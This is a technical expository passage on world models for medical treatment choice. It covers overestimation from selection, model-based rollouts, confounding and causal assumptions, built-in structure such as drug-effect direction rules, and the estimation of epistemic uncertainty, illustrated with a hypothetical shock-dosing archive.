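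With 1,000 treatments and errors that follow a bell curve, the treatment that looked best would appear to save about 96%. A program that picks one of three doses every hour for a day is selecting from more than 280 billion sequences. The errors in their estimated results are far from independent, so the exaggeration does not keep growing at that rate, but the program has many more chances to find an overestimate.

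A common remedy is to shrink each estimate towards a prior, meaning a judgement made before seeing the data. If true survival rates vary around an average m with standard deviation τ, and an estimate has standard error σ, then

shrunken estimate = m + (estimate − m) × τ²/(τ² + σ²)

In the example, the 20 treatments do not differ, so τ is 0 and every estimate moves back to 80%. If the true rates varied by 5 points, an estimate of 90% would move halfway, to 85%.

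Shrinking removes the exaggeration if m and τ describe how the treatments really vary and σ describes the errors in the estimates. The shrunken estimate is then right on average, even for the treatment that ranked first. Estimates with equal standard errors keep their order, so the hospital would choose the same treatment but with a less exaggerated forecast. When the standard errors differ, an estimate based on few patients shrinks more and may no longer rank first.

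The high dose has an estimated survival rate of 90%, with a standard error of 4.7 points. Suppose experience with similar drugs suggests that true survival rates average 80%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Taking this into account lowers the estimate for the high dose to about 83%, still above the standard dose, but by a much smaller margin.

The formula corrects only for errors that σ covers, and the usual standard error does not cover confounding. Shrinking also needs a sensible prior. There are no records for double the high dose, so the formula returns the prior mean of 80%, even though that dose might kill most patients.

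A high return inside the learned model is therefore weak evidence that the policy will work in the real world. For this reason, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends independent physical tests, fresh real data, and caution about uncertain predictions.

### Short rollouts and slow diseases

Errors compound less when rollouts are short. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, proposed running the model for only k steps at a time, starting from recorded real states. Many short rollouts from different points replace a few long ones from the beginning. Their method, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), also continues to collect real data as the policy changes.

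They proved that the real return of a policy can fall short of the return estimated from these rollouts by at most

2r × [γᵏ⁺¹ε_π/(1 − γ)² + γᵏε_π/(1 − γ) + kε_m/(1 − γ)]

where r is the largest reward, ε_π measures how far the new policy differs from the one that collected the data, and ε_m is the model's error under the new policy. The terms with ε_π shrink as k grows, because longer rollouts depend less on where the old policy happened to go. The term with ε_m grows with k. With a discount of 0.98, rewards up to 1 and a 1% model error, it adds one point for each step, so a five-step rollout adds 5 points on the 50-point scale.

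Using this formula requires knowing the model's error under a policy that has not yet collected data. When Janner and colleagues put in a cautious estimate based on the old policy, the best value of k was zero, which means not using the model at all. They justified using it only after measuring how its error grew as the policy changed. The error grew more slowly when the model had more training data. They could measure this because their robots were simulated, but a hospital cannot do so for a dosing policy that no doctor has followed.

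The experiments supported short rollouts. For a simulated hopping robot, the best schedule lengthened rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, though rollouts of a single step gave much of the same benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps gave worse results, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for effective learning. MBPO's policies did not seem to exploit the model's errors, since the model's predicted returns tended to be lower than the real ones.

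For slow diseases, short rollouts can miss the harm that matters most. Diabetes may take ten years, or 120 monthly steps, to damage a patient's eyes. A five-step rollout would show the change in blood sugar but not the loss of sight. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) analyzes the extreme case, in which rollouts have zero length and the resulting policy optimizes only immediate reward.

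A value model can estimate outcomes for the missing years, but it has to learn about them from the same records, and its estimates can also be too high. With a discount factor of 0.98 a month, harm ten years away counts for about 9% as much as harm today, so whoever sets the factor also decides how much weight to give a patient's later sight.

### Longer rollouts from fixed records

Newer models stay accurate for longer. Some reduce compounding error by predicting a whole stretch of the future at once instead of feeding each prediction into the next. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that one such system, the Diffusion World Model, lost no performance with rollouts of 31 steps. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), longer rollouts produced better robot policies throughout the range tested, probably because more rollouts reached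 the end of the task, where the policy could earn a reward. An older type of model in the same comparison was producing badly corrupted predictions on three tasks by step 100.

Long rollouts have a further advantage when the data are fixed. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) starts from how programs score an action. They add up the imagined rewards over H steps, then add γᴴ times the value model's estimate of all later rewards. With a discount γ of 0.98, the estimate has a weight of 0.90 after 5 steps and 0.02 after 200. If the value model is the main source of overestimates, a longer rollout can therefore be safer than a short one.

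NEUBAY, a system by Ni and colleagues for training inside a learned model, leaves out the penalties for uncertain rollouts that most such methods use. It trains 100 world models on the same records and ends a rollout when their predictions disagree more than they do anywhere in those records. Rollouts typically ran for 64 to 512 steps. On 12 datasets of simulated walking and running robots, NEUBAY scored 80.1 on average. With a stricter cut-off that ended rollouts much sooner, the score fell to 22.5 because the value estimates became far too high.

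Checking one step at a time can still miss a bad rollout. A small rise in a patient's blood pressure is plausible in any one hour, but perhaps not for 24 hours in a row. *In-Distribution Imagination for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore compares the whole imagined sequence with the recorded ones and ends the rollout when it no longer resembles them.

Neither method helps much with the high dose. NEUBAY set new records on 7 of 33 datasets, but it was among the best methods on only 3 of the 15 datasets with medium-quality data covering a narrow range of behaviour. The shock archive is narrower than most, with 99.6% of patients on one dose. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings for each dataset according to how well the finished policy did in the true environment, as is usual. For shock, that would mean trying out every candidate policy on real patients.

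## What built-in structure must supply when data cannot

Better rollouts do not add patients to the 40 who received the high dose. Chen and Zhu expect the model's structure to make up for such gaps. Structure here means anything developers build into the model rather than have it learn from the records, such as an equation for how fast the kidneys clear a drug. The most basic kind concerns cause and effect, and the shock archive shows why a model needs it.

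### Mild and severe cases

Suppose the archive also records whether each patient had mild or severe shock on arrival.

| | Mild | Severe | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| High dose | 29 of 30 survived (96.7%) | 7 of 10 (70%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Standard dose | 2,940 of 3,000 (98%) | 5,028 of 6,960 (72.2%) | 7,968 of 9,960 (80%) |

The high dose has the higher survival rate overall but a slightly lower one in each group, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. It happens here because 75% of the high-dose patients had mild shock, compared with 30% of the standard-dose patients. Doctors mostly gave the high dose to people who were likely to survive anyway, so severity confounds the comparison.

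The usual correction asks what would happen if every patient in the archive received the same dose:

P(survival | do(dose)) = Σ P(survival | dose, severity) × P(severity)

The sum runs over mild and severe cases. The term do(dose) means that someone sets the dose for everybody, whereas the raw survival rate for a dose covers only the patients whose doctors chose it. Of the 10,000 patients, 3,030 had mild shock and 6,970 had severe shock. The high dose would save 78.1% of patients (0.967 × 0.303 + 0.7 × 0.697), and the standard dose would save 80.0%.

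The correction turns the high dose's ten-point lead into a two-point deficit. This removes a bad reason for preferring the high dose, but it does not show that the high dose is worse. Only ten severe cases received it, and those ten patients now carry 70% of the weight in the estimate. By Wilson's formula, the true survival rate for such cases could be anywhere from 40% to 89%.

Leaving out one variable can change a decision. In an example from *Identification Design* (2025), a policymaker who sees only patients' treatments and outcomes adopts a treatment, while one who also sees a background characteristic of the patients declines it.

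### What more records would not settle

The correction works only if nurses graded severity before the dose. If they graded it six hours after treatment, some patients would count as mild because the drug had worked, and comparing them only with other mild patients would hide the benefit. If doctors had also assigned the doses at random, the right comparison would be the raw one, 90% against 80%.

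Both stories fit the same 10,000 records. A program given only dose, severity and survival cannot tell them apart, even with a million more records of the same kind. Time stamps would settle this question, but they would not help with a cause that nobody wrote down, such as a doctor's impression that a patient looked frail.

The causal hierarchy theorem, proved by Elias Bareinboim and co-authors, makes the point general. It uses three levels of question that the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished:

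- Association: how often did patients on the high dose survive?
- Intervention: how many would survive if a hospital gave everyone the high dose?
- Counterfactual: would this patient, who died on the standard dose, have lived on the high one?

According to the theorem, for almost every possible causal system, even complete knowledge of one level leaves some questions on the next level open. "Almost every" means that a system drawn at random has zero probability of being an exception. A world model trained only on records stays at the level of association, and moving up requires an experiment or an assumption.

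### From MeWM to a causal tumour simulator

Chen and Zhu's medical example is MeWM, a tumour simulator from *Medical World Model* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It is designed for TACE, a liver cancer procedure in which doctors inject chemotherapy into the artery that feeds the tumour and then block that artery. In MeWM, a general vision-language model proposes combinations of drugs and blocking materials, an image generator draws the CT scan that might follow each combination, and a survival model scores each generated scan for risk. A search then picks the combination with the lowest risk score.

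The generator receives the treatment as text. Training also pushes it to draw different tumours for different drug combinations, so that its output depends on the treatment. This encourages visible differences between the tumours drawn for two drugs, even if the drugs work equally well.

Yang and colleagues report that radiologists found the drawn tumours realistic, and that MeWM's advice improved doctors' choice of protocol by 13% on the F1 score, a measure that combines missed and mistaken choices. A perspective article with the same main title, *Medical World Model* (2026), objects that these tests measured plausibility and agreement with the protocol patients had received. They did not compare the drawn tumours with what later happened to patients outside the training data. A survey, *World Models* (2026), reports that a later system, CLARITY, beat MeWM by 12% at planning treatment for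 brain tumours, but according to the perspective, CLARITY's evidence has the same gap.

Gao, He and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeWM*, built a successor to MeWM around the difference between seeing a treatment and setting it. Sicker patients get different treatments, so a generator trained on hospital records can reproduce doctors' habits instead of the effects of the drugs. CaMeWM depends on three assumptions to get from one to the other:

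- Consistency: patients who received a treatment had the outcome that setting it would have produced. This fails if "high dose" covers both a slow drip and a quick injection with different effects.
- Exchangeability: among patients with the same recorded history, the choice of treatment has no further connection with how they would have fared. This fails if doctors acted on something they did not record.
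- Positivity: every kind of patient had a real chance of receiving each treatment. This is a formal version of support.

The records cannot confirm exchangeability. Gao and colleagues state that if the history omits a confounder, the causal claim fails no matter how accurate the generated images are.

Positivity is easier to check. CaMeWM estimates how likely doctors were to give a treatment to patients with a similar history, and does not simulate the treatment when that probability is below 5%. In the shock archive, doctors gave the high dose to 1% of mild cases and 0.14% of severe ones, so the same rule would prevent simulating the high dose for anyone.

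Gao and colleagues estimate from 79 treatment records that CaMeWM's choices would add 9.6 weeks to average survival over three years, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 18.1 weeks. No patient received treatment on its advice, and the estimate depends on the same untestable assumption as the simulator.

### Other kinds of structure

Modellers supply a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, before training starts. They should correct for severity if the graph has an arrow from severity to dose, but not if the arrow runs from dose to severity.

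Conservation laws and drug kinetics enter as equations. If A is the amount of a drug in the body, R the rate at which a drip supplies it and k the fraction that the body clears each hour, then

change in A per hour = R − k × A

By conservation of mass, every milligram of a drug supplied either stays in the body or leaves it. The body clears the drug at a rate proportional to the amount present, with rate constant k. If a drip supplies 10 mg an hour and k is 0.5 per hour, the amount in the body settles at 20 mg. If failing kidneys halve k, it settles at 40 mg. In a hybrid model, a neural network might estimate k from a patient's records, and the model would then use these two rules to calculate the amount of drug in the body.

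Such a model can predict the amount of drug in the body at double the high dose, which no patient in the archive received. *Medical World Model* cites a hybrid model that coped with dosing schedules absent from its training data, and attributes this to the built-in equations. But the equation predicts only the amount of drug, not its effects, so somebody still has to guess or test whether an untried dose such as 40 mg would save a patient or kill them.

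Equations are also scarce outside a few well-studied systems. Glucose control is among the best modeled, and US regulators have accepted a diabetes simulator in place of some animal tests. *Medical World Model* notes that equations for different organs do not combine easily, and that few datasets track several organs closely enough for a model to learn the connections between them. Shock, in which the heart, kidneys and lungs may all be failing, is much harder to model than glucose control.

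Physiological bounds are a simpler kind of built-in structure. A developer can cut off any prediction outside the survivable range, or penalise it in training. In *Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models*, Xu, Konz and colleagues (2026) deliberately left such bounds out of their model of intensive care and built in the directions of drug effects instead. Bounds cannot rule out a prediction that a drug lowers blood pressure from 80 to 70 when the drug in fact raises it, because both values are possible.

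### Accurate forecasts that get the direction wrong

Doctors give vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, to patients whose pressure is falling. A model trained on the records may therefore associate higher doses with lower pressure. Other models do not use the dose at all. Xu and colleagues cite a test of 81 models of sepsis patients in which replacing the recorded doses with zeros left the prediction error essentially unchanged.

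Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Divergence of Accuracy and Mechanism Consistency*, tested how common the problem is. They trained seven types of forecasting model on eight public datasets, from greenhouses and district heating to anaesthesia and intensive care. Before training, they wrote down 21 effects with known directions, such as "opening a vent lowers the air temperature". They then raised or lowered one action by ten percentile points, held everything else fixed, and checked which way the forecast moved.

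Averaged over the five datasets where the test applied, every design tested got the direction right between 46% and 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The design with the lowest forecasting error was at or below chance on four of the five. The exception was district heating, where opening a valve directly increases the flow. The records already show this effect, so the models got the direction right there at least 88% of the time.

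These models forecast well because doctors and control systems keep behaving as they did in the training data. But a doctor choosing a dose wants to know what happens when someone behaves differently. This mismatch can also arise outside records with confounding. In *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that in simulated robot tasks, a model's prediction error could favour actions that ended further from the goal than the recorded action did.

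Wang (2026), in *A Patient World Model for Early Forecasting of Digital Health Campaign Outcomes*, trained a model on 147,173 people in a US advertising campaign for a heart drug. Given four weeks of data and the record of who later saw which advertisements, the model forecast 691 further new prescriptions by the end of the year. The true number was 711.

Wang then used the same approach to predict what would happen if the advertisements stopped. The predicted share of people visiting a specialist rose from 0.31 to 0.89. If this were a causal effect, the campaign would be keeping people away from doctors. But the forecast rose because the records of a person's exposure end once they make the visit, so the model had learned that "no more advertisements" usually means "about to see a specialist". Cutting exposure to a quarter hardly changed the forecast (0.312). The error appeared only at zero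 exposure, which was outside the support of the model's training data.

A model of shock could fail in the same way. Doctors stop the drug when a patient recovers, so the model may predict excellent health for a patient who is given no drug at all.

### Building in the right direction

Xu and colleagues tried to correct this with PhysioWorld, a model of patients in intensive care. It contains 70 rules covering 28 drugs, each giving the direction in which a drug moves one vital sign. The rules leave out the size of the effect, which the model learns from the records. At each step PhysioWorld does the following:

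1. It predicts the patient's next state with the recorded doses.
2. It predicts the state again with those doses set to zero.
3. It takes the difference as the effect of the drugs.
4. If the difference goes against a rule, it sets that part of the effect to zero. An effect of +6 on blood pressure from a vasopressor stays, while an effect of −4 becomes 0.
5. It adds the corrected effect to the zero-dose prediction and carries the result into the next step.

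When two active drugs push a vital sign in opposite directions, PhysioWorld applies no rule to it.

In the main test, models learned from patients who received little of a drug and then made predictions for patients who received a lot, or the reverse. For vasopressors, the average error was 11.15 without rules and 9.42 with them. Assuming that nothing would change gave an error of 10.83, which was lower than that of the model without rules. The way the rules were added also affected the error. Penalising violations during training reduced it only to 11.10, while correcting only the final prediction reduced it to 9.65.

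Xu and colleagues then changed the rules but kept the same method. The skill score below is the fraction by which a model reduces error outside the training conditions, compared with assuming no change.

| Rules built into the model | Skill |
|---|---|
| All 70 true directions | 0.198 |
| Half of the true directions | 0.152 |
| True directions plus effect sizes estimated from the records | 0.093 |
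| No rules | 0.053 |
| Half of the directions reversed | 0.024 |
| Directions estimated from the records | 0.005 |
| All directions reversed | −0.058 |

This is good evidence for Chen and Zhu's claim, because the structure produced the benefit with no change to the archive. The benefit also depended on the rules being true. Directions estimated from the records matched pharmacology for only 48% of the 70 pairs, no better than chance, so the model could not have learned the rules from the records.

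Pharmacologists found them through experiments on animals, volunteers and earlier patients. Such built-in structure summarizes other people's trial and error. It can reduce how much a model depends on one hospital's archive, but somebody had to collect the evidence, and nobody has done so for a truly new treatment.

The rules also don't determine which dose to choose, since both doses of the shock drug raise blood pressure. PhysioWorld predicts vital signs, but a drug can improve a patient's blood pressure without improving their chance of survival.

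### Models that agree on risk and disagree on harm

Suppose a perfect trial established that 72% of severe cases survive on the standard dose and 70% on the high dose. Out of every 100 severe cases, switching to the high dose might kill two patients and save nobody, or it might kill 30 who would have lived and save 28 who would have died. The survival rates are the same in both scenarios, and no trial can tell them apart because each patient receives only one dose.

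This gap lies between the intervention and counterfactual levels of the hierarchy. *Same Predictions, Different Harms* (Qi and Xiong, 2026) shows that it affects simulators of patients too. In its example, each of two treatments leaves patients in one of three health states with equal probability, and half the patients in every state then have a bad outcome. Two versions of this example produce identical risk tables. In one, each patient's outcome is the same whichever state they reach, so switching treatment harms nobody. In the other, switching always moves a patient to a different state, and the state often decides the outcome, so a third of patients end up worse off and a third better off.

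*The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026) gives a similar pair of simulators with the same average benefit, but in one of them nearly 40% of patients are harmed.

Built-in structure can narrow the range of possible answers without settling on one. In Qi and Xiong's example, the averages alone allow for a switch in treatment to harm up to 50% of patients. Two assumptions lower that limit to 33%: that chance events in the later stage are independent of those in the first, and that patients respond to a health state in the same way whichever treatment led to it. If each assumption may be wrong by 5 percentage points, the limit rises to 38%. Once the allowed errors add up to 33 points, the assumptions no longer lower the limit.

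Qi and Xiong also tried their method on two public simulators and reported little gain. In one, the dependence between stages was too small to detect. In the other, the method gave no tighter limits than a simpler calculation.

Robotics researchers can make stronger assumptions than doctors can. *WhatIf* (2026) describes a model that predicts what would have happened on a given attempt if the robot had moved differently while friction and mass stayed the same. Doctors rarely know which features of a patient affect the outcome in the way friction and mass do for a robot.

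Some researchers think doctors should not choose treatments by this kind of harm. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) argues that such harm cannot be observed even in a perfect trial, and that it can rank treatments in a circle, with A less harmful than B, B less harmful than C, and C less harmful than A. Average survival has neither problem, so a hospital can use it to compare doses among patients similar to the one being treated. A simulator that also reports a number harmed should give that number as a range and state the assumptions behind it.

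### When the rule is wrong

Built-in rules make a model more confident whether or not the rules are true. Zhang and colleagues added a training penalty for forecasts that moved against the known direction of an effect, and applied it to 12 of their 21 effects. On those 12, average agreement with the known direction rose above 99%, and forecasting accuracy barely changed. But three of the nine effects without a penalty moved further from the correct direction. One was the effect of a building's thermostat in cooling mode. Training had penalised errors in heating mode, where the effect has the opposite sign. Zhang and colleagues warn that the penalty would enforce a wrong direction just as firmly as a right one.

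Ordinary testing may not reveal a bad rule. On patients like those in the training data, PhysioWorld's error was 7.95 whether it used its true rules or none. Since this test didn't show any benefit from true rules, it may also miss the damage from false ones.

Some infants with neuroblastoma, a cancer of immature nerve cells, recover without treatment, so doctors sometimes choose to watch and wait. Chen and Zhu give a tumour that shrinks without treatment as an example of an impossible rollout. A simulator with this false rule built in would attribute every recovery to whatever treatment it simulated, and would then recommend chemotherapy for children who do not need it.

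A developer can make such a rule hard or soft. A hard rule gives spontaneous shrinkage a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. A soft rule might give it a probability of 1 in 1,000. If a series of scans is 100 times more likely under spontaneous shrinkage than under any other explanation, the probability rises to about 9%, and a second, independent series of the same strength raises it to 91%. Evidence can therefore correct a soft rule that is wrong, but soft rules also allow more impossible rollouts, and in Xu and colleagues' test the soft version hardly helped.

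Hard rules make most sense where an exception would violate the laws of physics, such as a drug appearing in the blood without anyone giving it. Rules about disease usually have exceptions. CaMeWM restricts the detailed changes in its simulated scans to the original tumour and a margin of about 4 mm. This prevents the generator from altering healthy tissue at random, but it assumes, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, that treatment changes nothing further away.

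### Comparing options without training a policy

*Medical World Model* proposes using only the predictive half of the method behind systems such as Dreamer in medicine. A clinical simulator would predict the effects of each treatment, and a doctor would compare the predictions and choose a treatment. No program would train a policy on the simulator's rollouts.

One of the article's reasons is that medicine has no single reward, because patients weigh survival against side effects and quality of life. Another is that a policy trained on rollouts would exploit the simulator's errors, including those caused by confounding.

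Comparing only a few options reduces the exploitation. If two treatments are equally good, the better-looking one will appear about 0.56 standard errors too good on average, compared with 1.87 for the best-looking of 20 equally good treatments. A doctor may also notice that a predicted recovery makes no sense, a check that a training algorithm does not perform.

The restriction may leave a good adaptive policy undiscovered, because a doctor can compare two starting doses but not the billions of ways to adjust a dose every hour for a day. *Medical World Model* keeps automated planning as a distant goal and reports that nobody has yet validated such a planner prospectively in patients.

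Confounding also remains when a person makes the choice. A doctor who compares the two doses in a simulator that leaves out severity will still see 90% against 80%. The article therefore asks for stronger evidence before a simulator is used to compare treatments than before it is used to project the course of a single treatment. That evidence can be randomised data, causal methods applied to records, or agreement with published trials.

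## How a model estimates what it does not know

A world model predicts survival for any dose, whether thousands of patients received that dose or none did. A doctor comparing two doses therefore also needs an estimate of the model's epistemic uncertainty. Most methods estimate this by generating several predictions for the same patient and measuring how much they differ. The predictions should be nearly the same when the records contain enough data to determine the answer, and should vary widely when they don't.

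### Four kinds of estimator

An ensemble is a group of models that learn the same task separately. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, describe a version that is common in robotics. For shock patients it would work like this:

1. The developer makes five copies of the archive by drawing patients at random with replacement, so each copy includes some patients twice and leaves others out.
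2. Five neural networks with different random starting values each train on one copy.
3. All five take in the same patient state and dose. Each puts out an average prediction for the next state and a variance around it.
4. The differences among the five averages are the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The five variances represent aleatoric uncertainty.

A simpler version, the deep ensemble, trains every network on the full archive and relies on the random starting values for variety.

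Dropout sampling needs only one network. During training, the program switches off a random selection of the network's units at every step, which stops predictions from depending on a few of them. Developers normally switch all the units back on after training. In dropout sampling, they keep switching off random units, run the same patient's data through the network several times, and use the variance of the results as the estimate of uncertainty.

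Bayesian methods start from a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the model. They then raise the probability of settings that predict the records well and lower the rest, which gives the posterior. The spread of predictions across the posterior is the epistemic uncertainty. For a single survival rate the calculation is exact. If every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand, and s of n patients survive, the posterior has mean m = (s + 1)/(n + 2) and variance m(1 − m)/(n + 3). For severe shock this gives:

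| Dose | Survivors | Posterior mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5,028 of 6,960 | 72.2% | 0.5 points |
| High | 7 of 10 | 66.7% | 13.1 points |
| Double the high dose | no patients | 50.0% | 28.9 points |

A neural network has too many parameters for an exact calculation of the posterior. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, note that common approximations often explore only the area around one good setting of the parameters and miss the others. Some researchers treat the members of an ensemble as a rough sample from the posterior, but *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) warns against this.

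Distance and density methods measure how unusual the input is, rather than the spread of predictions. The widely used Mahalanobis distance measures how far a case lies from the average training case in units of normal variation, allowing for readings that tend to move together. Density methods fit a probability distribution to the training cases and flag new cases where the density is low. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* that a measure based on the state alone misses unfamiliar combinations of state and action, such as the high dose for a patient over eighty.

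### Splitting the variance

Let y be 1 if a patient survives and 0 if not, and let each model in an ensemble predict a survival probability p. The variance of y then splits into two parts:

Var(y) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The average of p(1 − p) is the aleatoric estimate, the chance that would remain if each model were right. The variance of p is the epistemic estimate. Suppose five models make these predictions for a patient with severe shock:

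| Dose | Five predictions | Mean | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.19000 | 0.02000 | 0.21000 |
| Standard | 0.71, 0.72, 0.72, 0.72, 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.20156 | 0.00004 | 0.20160 |

The total variance is almost equal for the two doses, because survival is far from certain on either. But the epistemic part is 500 times larger for the high dose, where its square root is 14 percentage points. A doctor who saw only the totals would not learn that the high-dose forecast is based on much less evidence.

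For a continuous quantity such as blood pressure, the aleatoric part is the average of the predicted variances and the epistemic part is the variance of the predicted means. The split can also use entropy instead of variance. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) avoids the entropy version, partly because that version's epistemic term does not peak under complete ignorance. Conformal prediction, which puts a range with a guaranteed success rate around each forecast, does not separate the two parts.

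### Whether the split is well defined

The arithmetic is sound, but researchers disagree about what the two parts mean. A coin toss usually counts as aleatoric. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance, which would make that uncertainty epistemic. Similarly, when the archive has no record of severity, the variance of survival on the standard dose is 0.160, and all of it looks like chance. Once nurses record severity, the average variance within each group is 0.146. Uncertainty is therefore irreducible only relative to what the hospital measures. According to *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023), the statistician Hora argued in 1996 that there is often no unique way to separate the two parts.

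*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) calls the usual discussion of these terms incoherent because it uses two words for more than two quantities. "Aleatoric", for example, can mean the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data or the model's current estimate of randomness, which can all differ. The paper proposes starting from a decision and the loss that a wrong choice would cause. Uncertainty is then the loss a person should expect from the best available choice, and the reducible part is how much further data would lower that loss. Two hospitals that weigh errors differently could therefore properly use different measures of uncertainty.

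*Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, describes three schools of thought on epistemic uncertainty that can give opposite answers. Suppose the evidence leaves only two possibilities, that a drug saves every patient of some type or that it saves none. The first school measures disagreement between the possibilities, so it rates epistemic uncertainty as high as it can be (0.25 in the formula above, with no aleatoric uncertainty). The second counts the possibilities that remain, so it rates the uncertainty as low. The third measures how close the patient is to well-covered data, which the example doesn't specify, so its answer could be high or low.

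Practical tests also give mixed results. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a benchmark on small photographs in which the epistemic and aleatoric estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.88, so they carried much the same information. It adds that later work qualified this result, finding that the epistemic estimate's correlation with aleatoric uncertainty depended on training. The correlation was 0.985 for a model adapted from a pretrained one and 0.312 for a model trained from scratch.

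Models can be designed to separate their estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty more clearly. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains one output on prediction error and another on disagreement between human labellers, and reports much lower correlation between the two estimates on five benchmarks. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) provides 13 partly synthetic datasets with known uncertainty values, so developers can at least test how well a method separates the two kinds of uncertainty before using it.

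### Models that agree and are all wrong

A more serious problem for the high dose is error that every model shares. The members of a deep ensemble learn from the same records, so their disagreement shows how much the result depends on random starting values, but not how it would change with a different 10,000 patients. Jiménez and colleagues measured how much variation this misses, using artificial data so that they could draw new datasets freely. They compared a ten-member ensemble with a reference group trained on 20 separate datasets from ten random starts each. The ensemble captured only the variation due to random starts. Every other method they tried, including resampling the records as in the five-copy version, also gave estimates below the reference.

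Even the reference group would miss a systematic error common to all its members. Worse, the standard formula files such an error under chance, because a model that learns its own noise level from its mistakes ends up with

learned variance = true variance + (systematic error)²

Suppose blood pressure an hour after a dose varies by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, and all five networks predict it 10 points too high. They learn a variance of 25 + 100 = 125, or a standard deviation of about 11 points. The epistemic estimate is close to zero, so a reader would conclude that blood pressure is unpredictable when in fact the models are wrong.

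Bigger networks may not give better estimates of epistemic uncertainty. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) discusses earlier work in which the estimate shrank as models grew, even though the training data stayed scarce.

Confounding is a shared error of this kind. *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (Jesson, Mindermann and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three reasons for not knowing how a person would respond to treatment. The records may include nobody similar, include only similar people who all got the same treatment, or omit a confounder. Disagreement between models can reveal the first two. *Identifying Causal-Effect Inference Failure with Uncertainty-Aware Models* (2020) shows that if either treatment lacks data for a type of patient, predictions for that treatment vary between models,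 and so does the estimated difference between treatments.

An omitted confounder does not make the networks disagree. If the severity column were missing, all five networks would learn the high dose's misleading ten-point lead, and more records would make them agree more closely.

### When imagined states drift back to familiar ones

A rollout adds another difficulty, because each estimate covers one step and errors accumulate over many. Berger and colleagues tested whether disagreement at each step still tracks the total error in the recurrent state-space model, the design behind Dreamer. They used four simulated tasks, one in which a cart swings up a pole and three in which different robots run or hop. They trained the system five times on each task with each of two variants of the model, using different random seeds and a million steps per run. Alongside each model, they trained an ensemble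 of five networks to predict its next internal state.

From each training run, the researchers picked the ten starting states with the least disagreement and the ten with the most, and generated ten 50-step rollouts from each state. They then replayed the same actions in the simulator and used a decoder, trained to turn internal states into body positions, to measure how far the imagined body was from the true one.

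The error grew during rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar states. Disagreement among the five networks stayed low throughout the rollouts from familiar states. In those from unfamiliar states, it began high but soon fell to the same low level, even though the predicted position of the robot's body was still wrong. Maps of the internal states suggested that the model's transitions pulled rollouts towards regions with plenty of training data, where the networks agreed. When a more conventional ensemble, which predicted the robot's physical state directly, started from an unfamiliar state, its predictions became unstable and its disagreement was high, so a developer would have had a warning.

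The model also systematically overestimated rewards. Berger and colleagues started from 1,000 random states per training run and compared the reward the model predicted with the reward the simulator gave for the same actions. The model's predictions were accurate when it received a real observation at every step. The overestimates probably arose because the familiar regions are those a trained policy visits, where rewards are high.

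In a model of the shock archive, a simulated patient on double the high dose might within a few steps reach the state of someone recovering on the standard dose. All five networks would then agree about the next hour of an ordinary recovery, but their agreement would not be evidence that a real patient on double the high dose would have reached that state.

The study tested two variants of one design in simulation, with ensembles as the only estimator. Its agents collected new data as they trained, so the study did not test models limited to fixed records. Berger and colleagues describe the visual evidence from the maps as observations rather than definitive findings. They did not measure whether the inflated rewards made the policies worse.

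Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, found a related failure in a driving simulator. They trained a small network, called a probe, to detect from a world model's internal state whether an obstacle was ahead. They measured the probe by AUC, the probability that it scores a random case with an obstacle above a random case without one, so 0.5 means guessing. The probe's AUC was 0.85 on states that included the current camera image, 0.79 after one imagined step, and 0.71 after 15, as the imagined states lost information about the obstacle.

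Disagreement among five prediction networks did not reveal obstacles, scoring 0.52 as a detector after one step and 0.51 after 15. The car avoided all 28 obstacles when the simulator supplied their coordinates, but none when it relied on the world model.

This experiment used one model trained from a single seed. The probe was trained only on states with a camera image, so part of the decline may come from using it on imagined states. Kwon and colleagues argue that this mismatch alone would cause one drop at the first step, whereas the score kept falling. They agree, however, that a probe trained on imagined states would be a better test.

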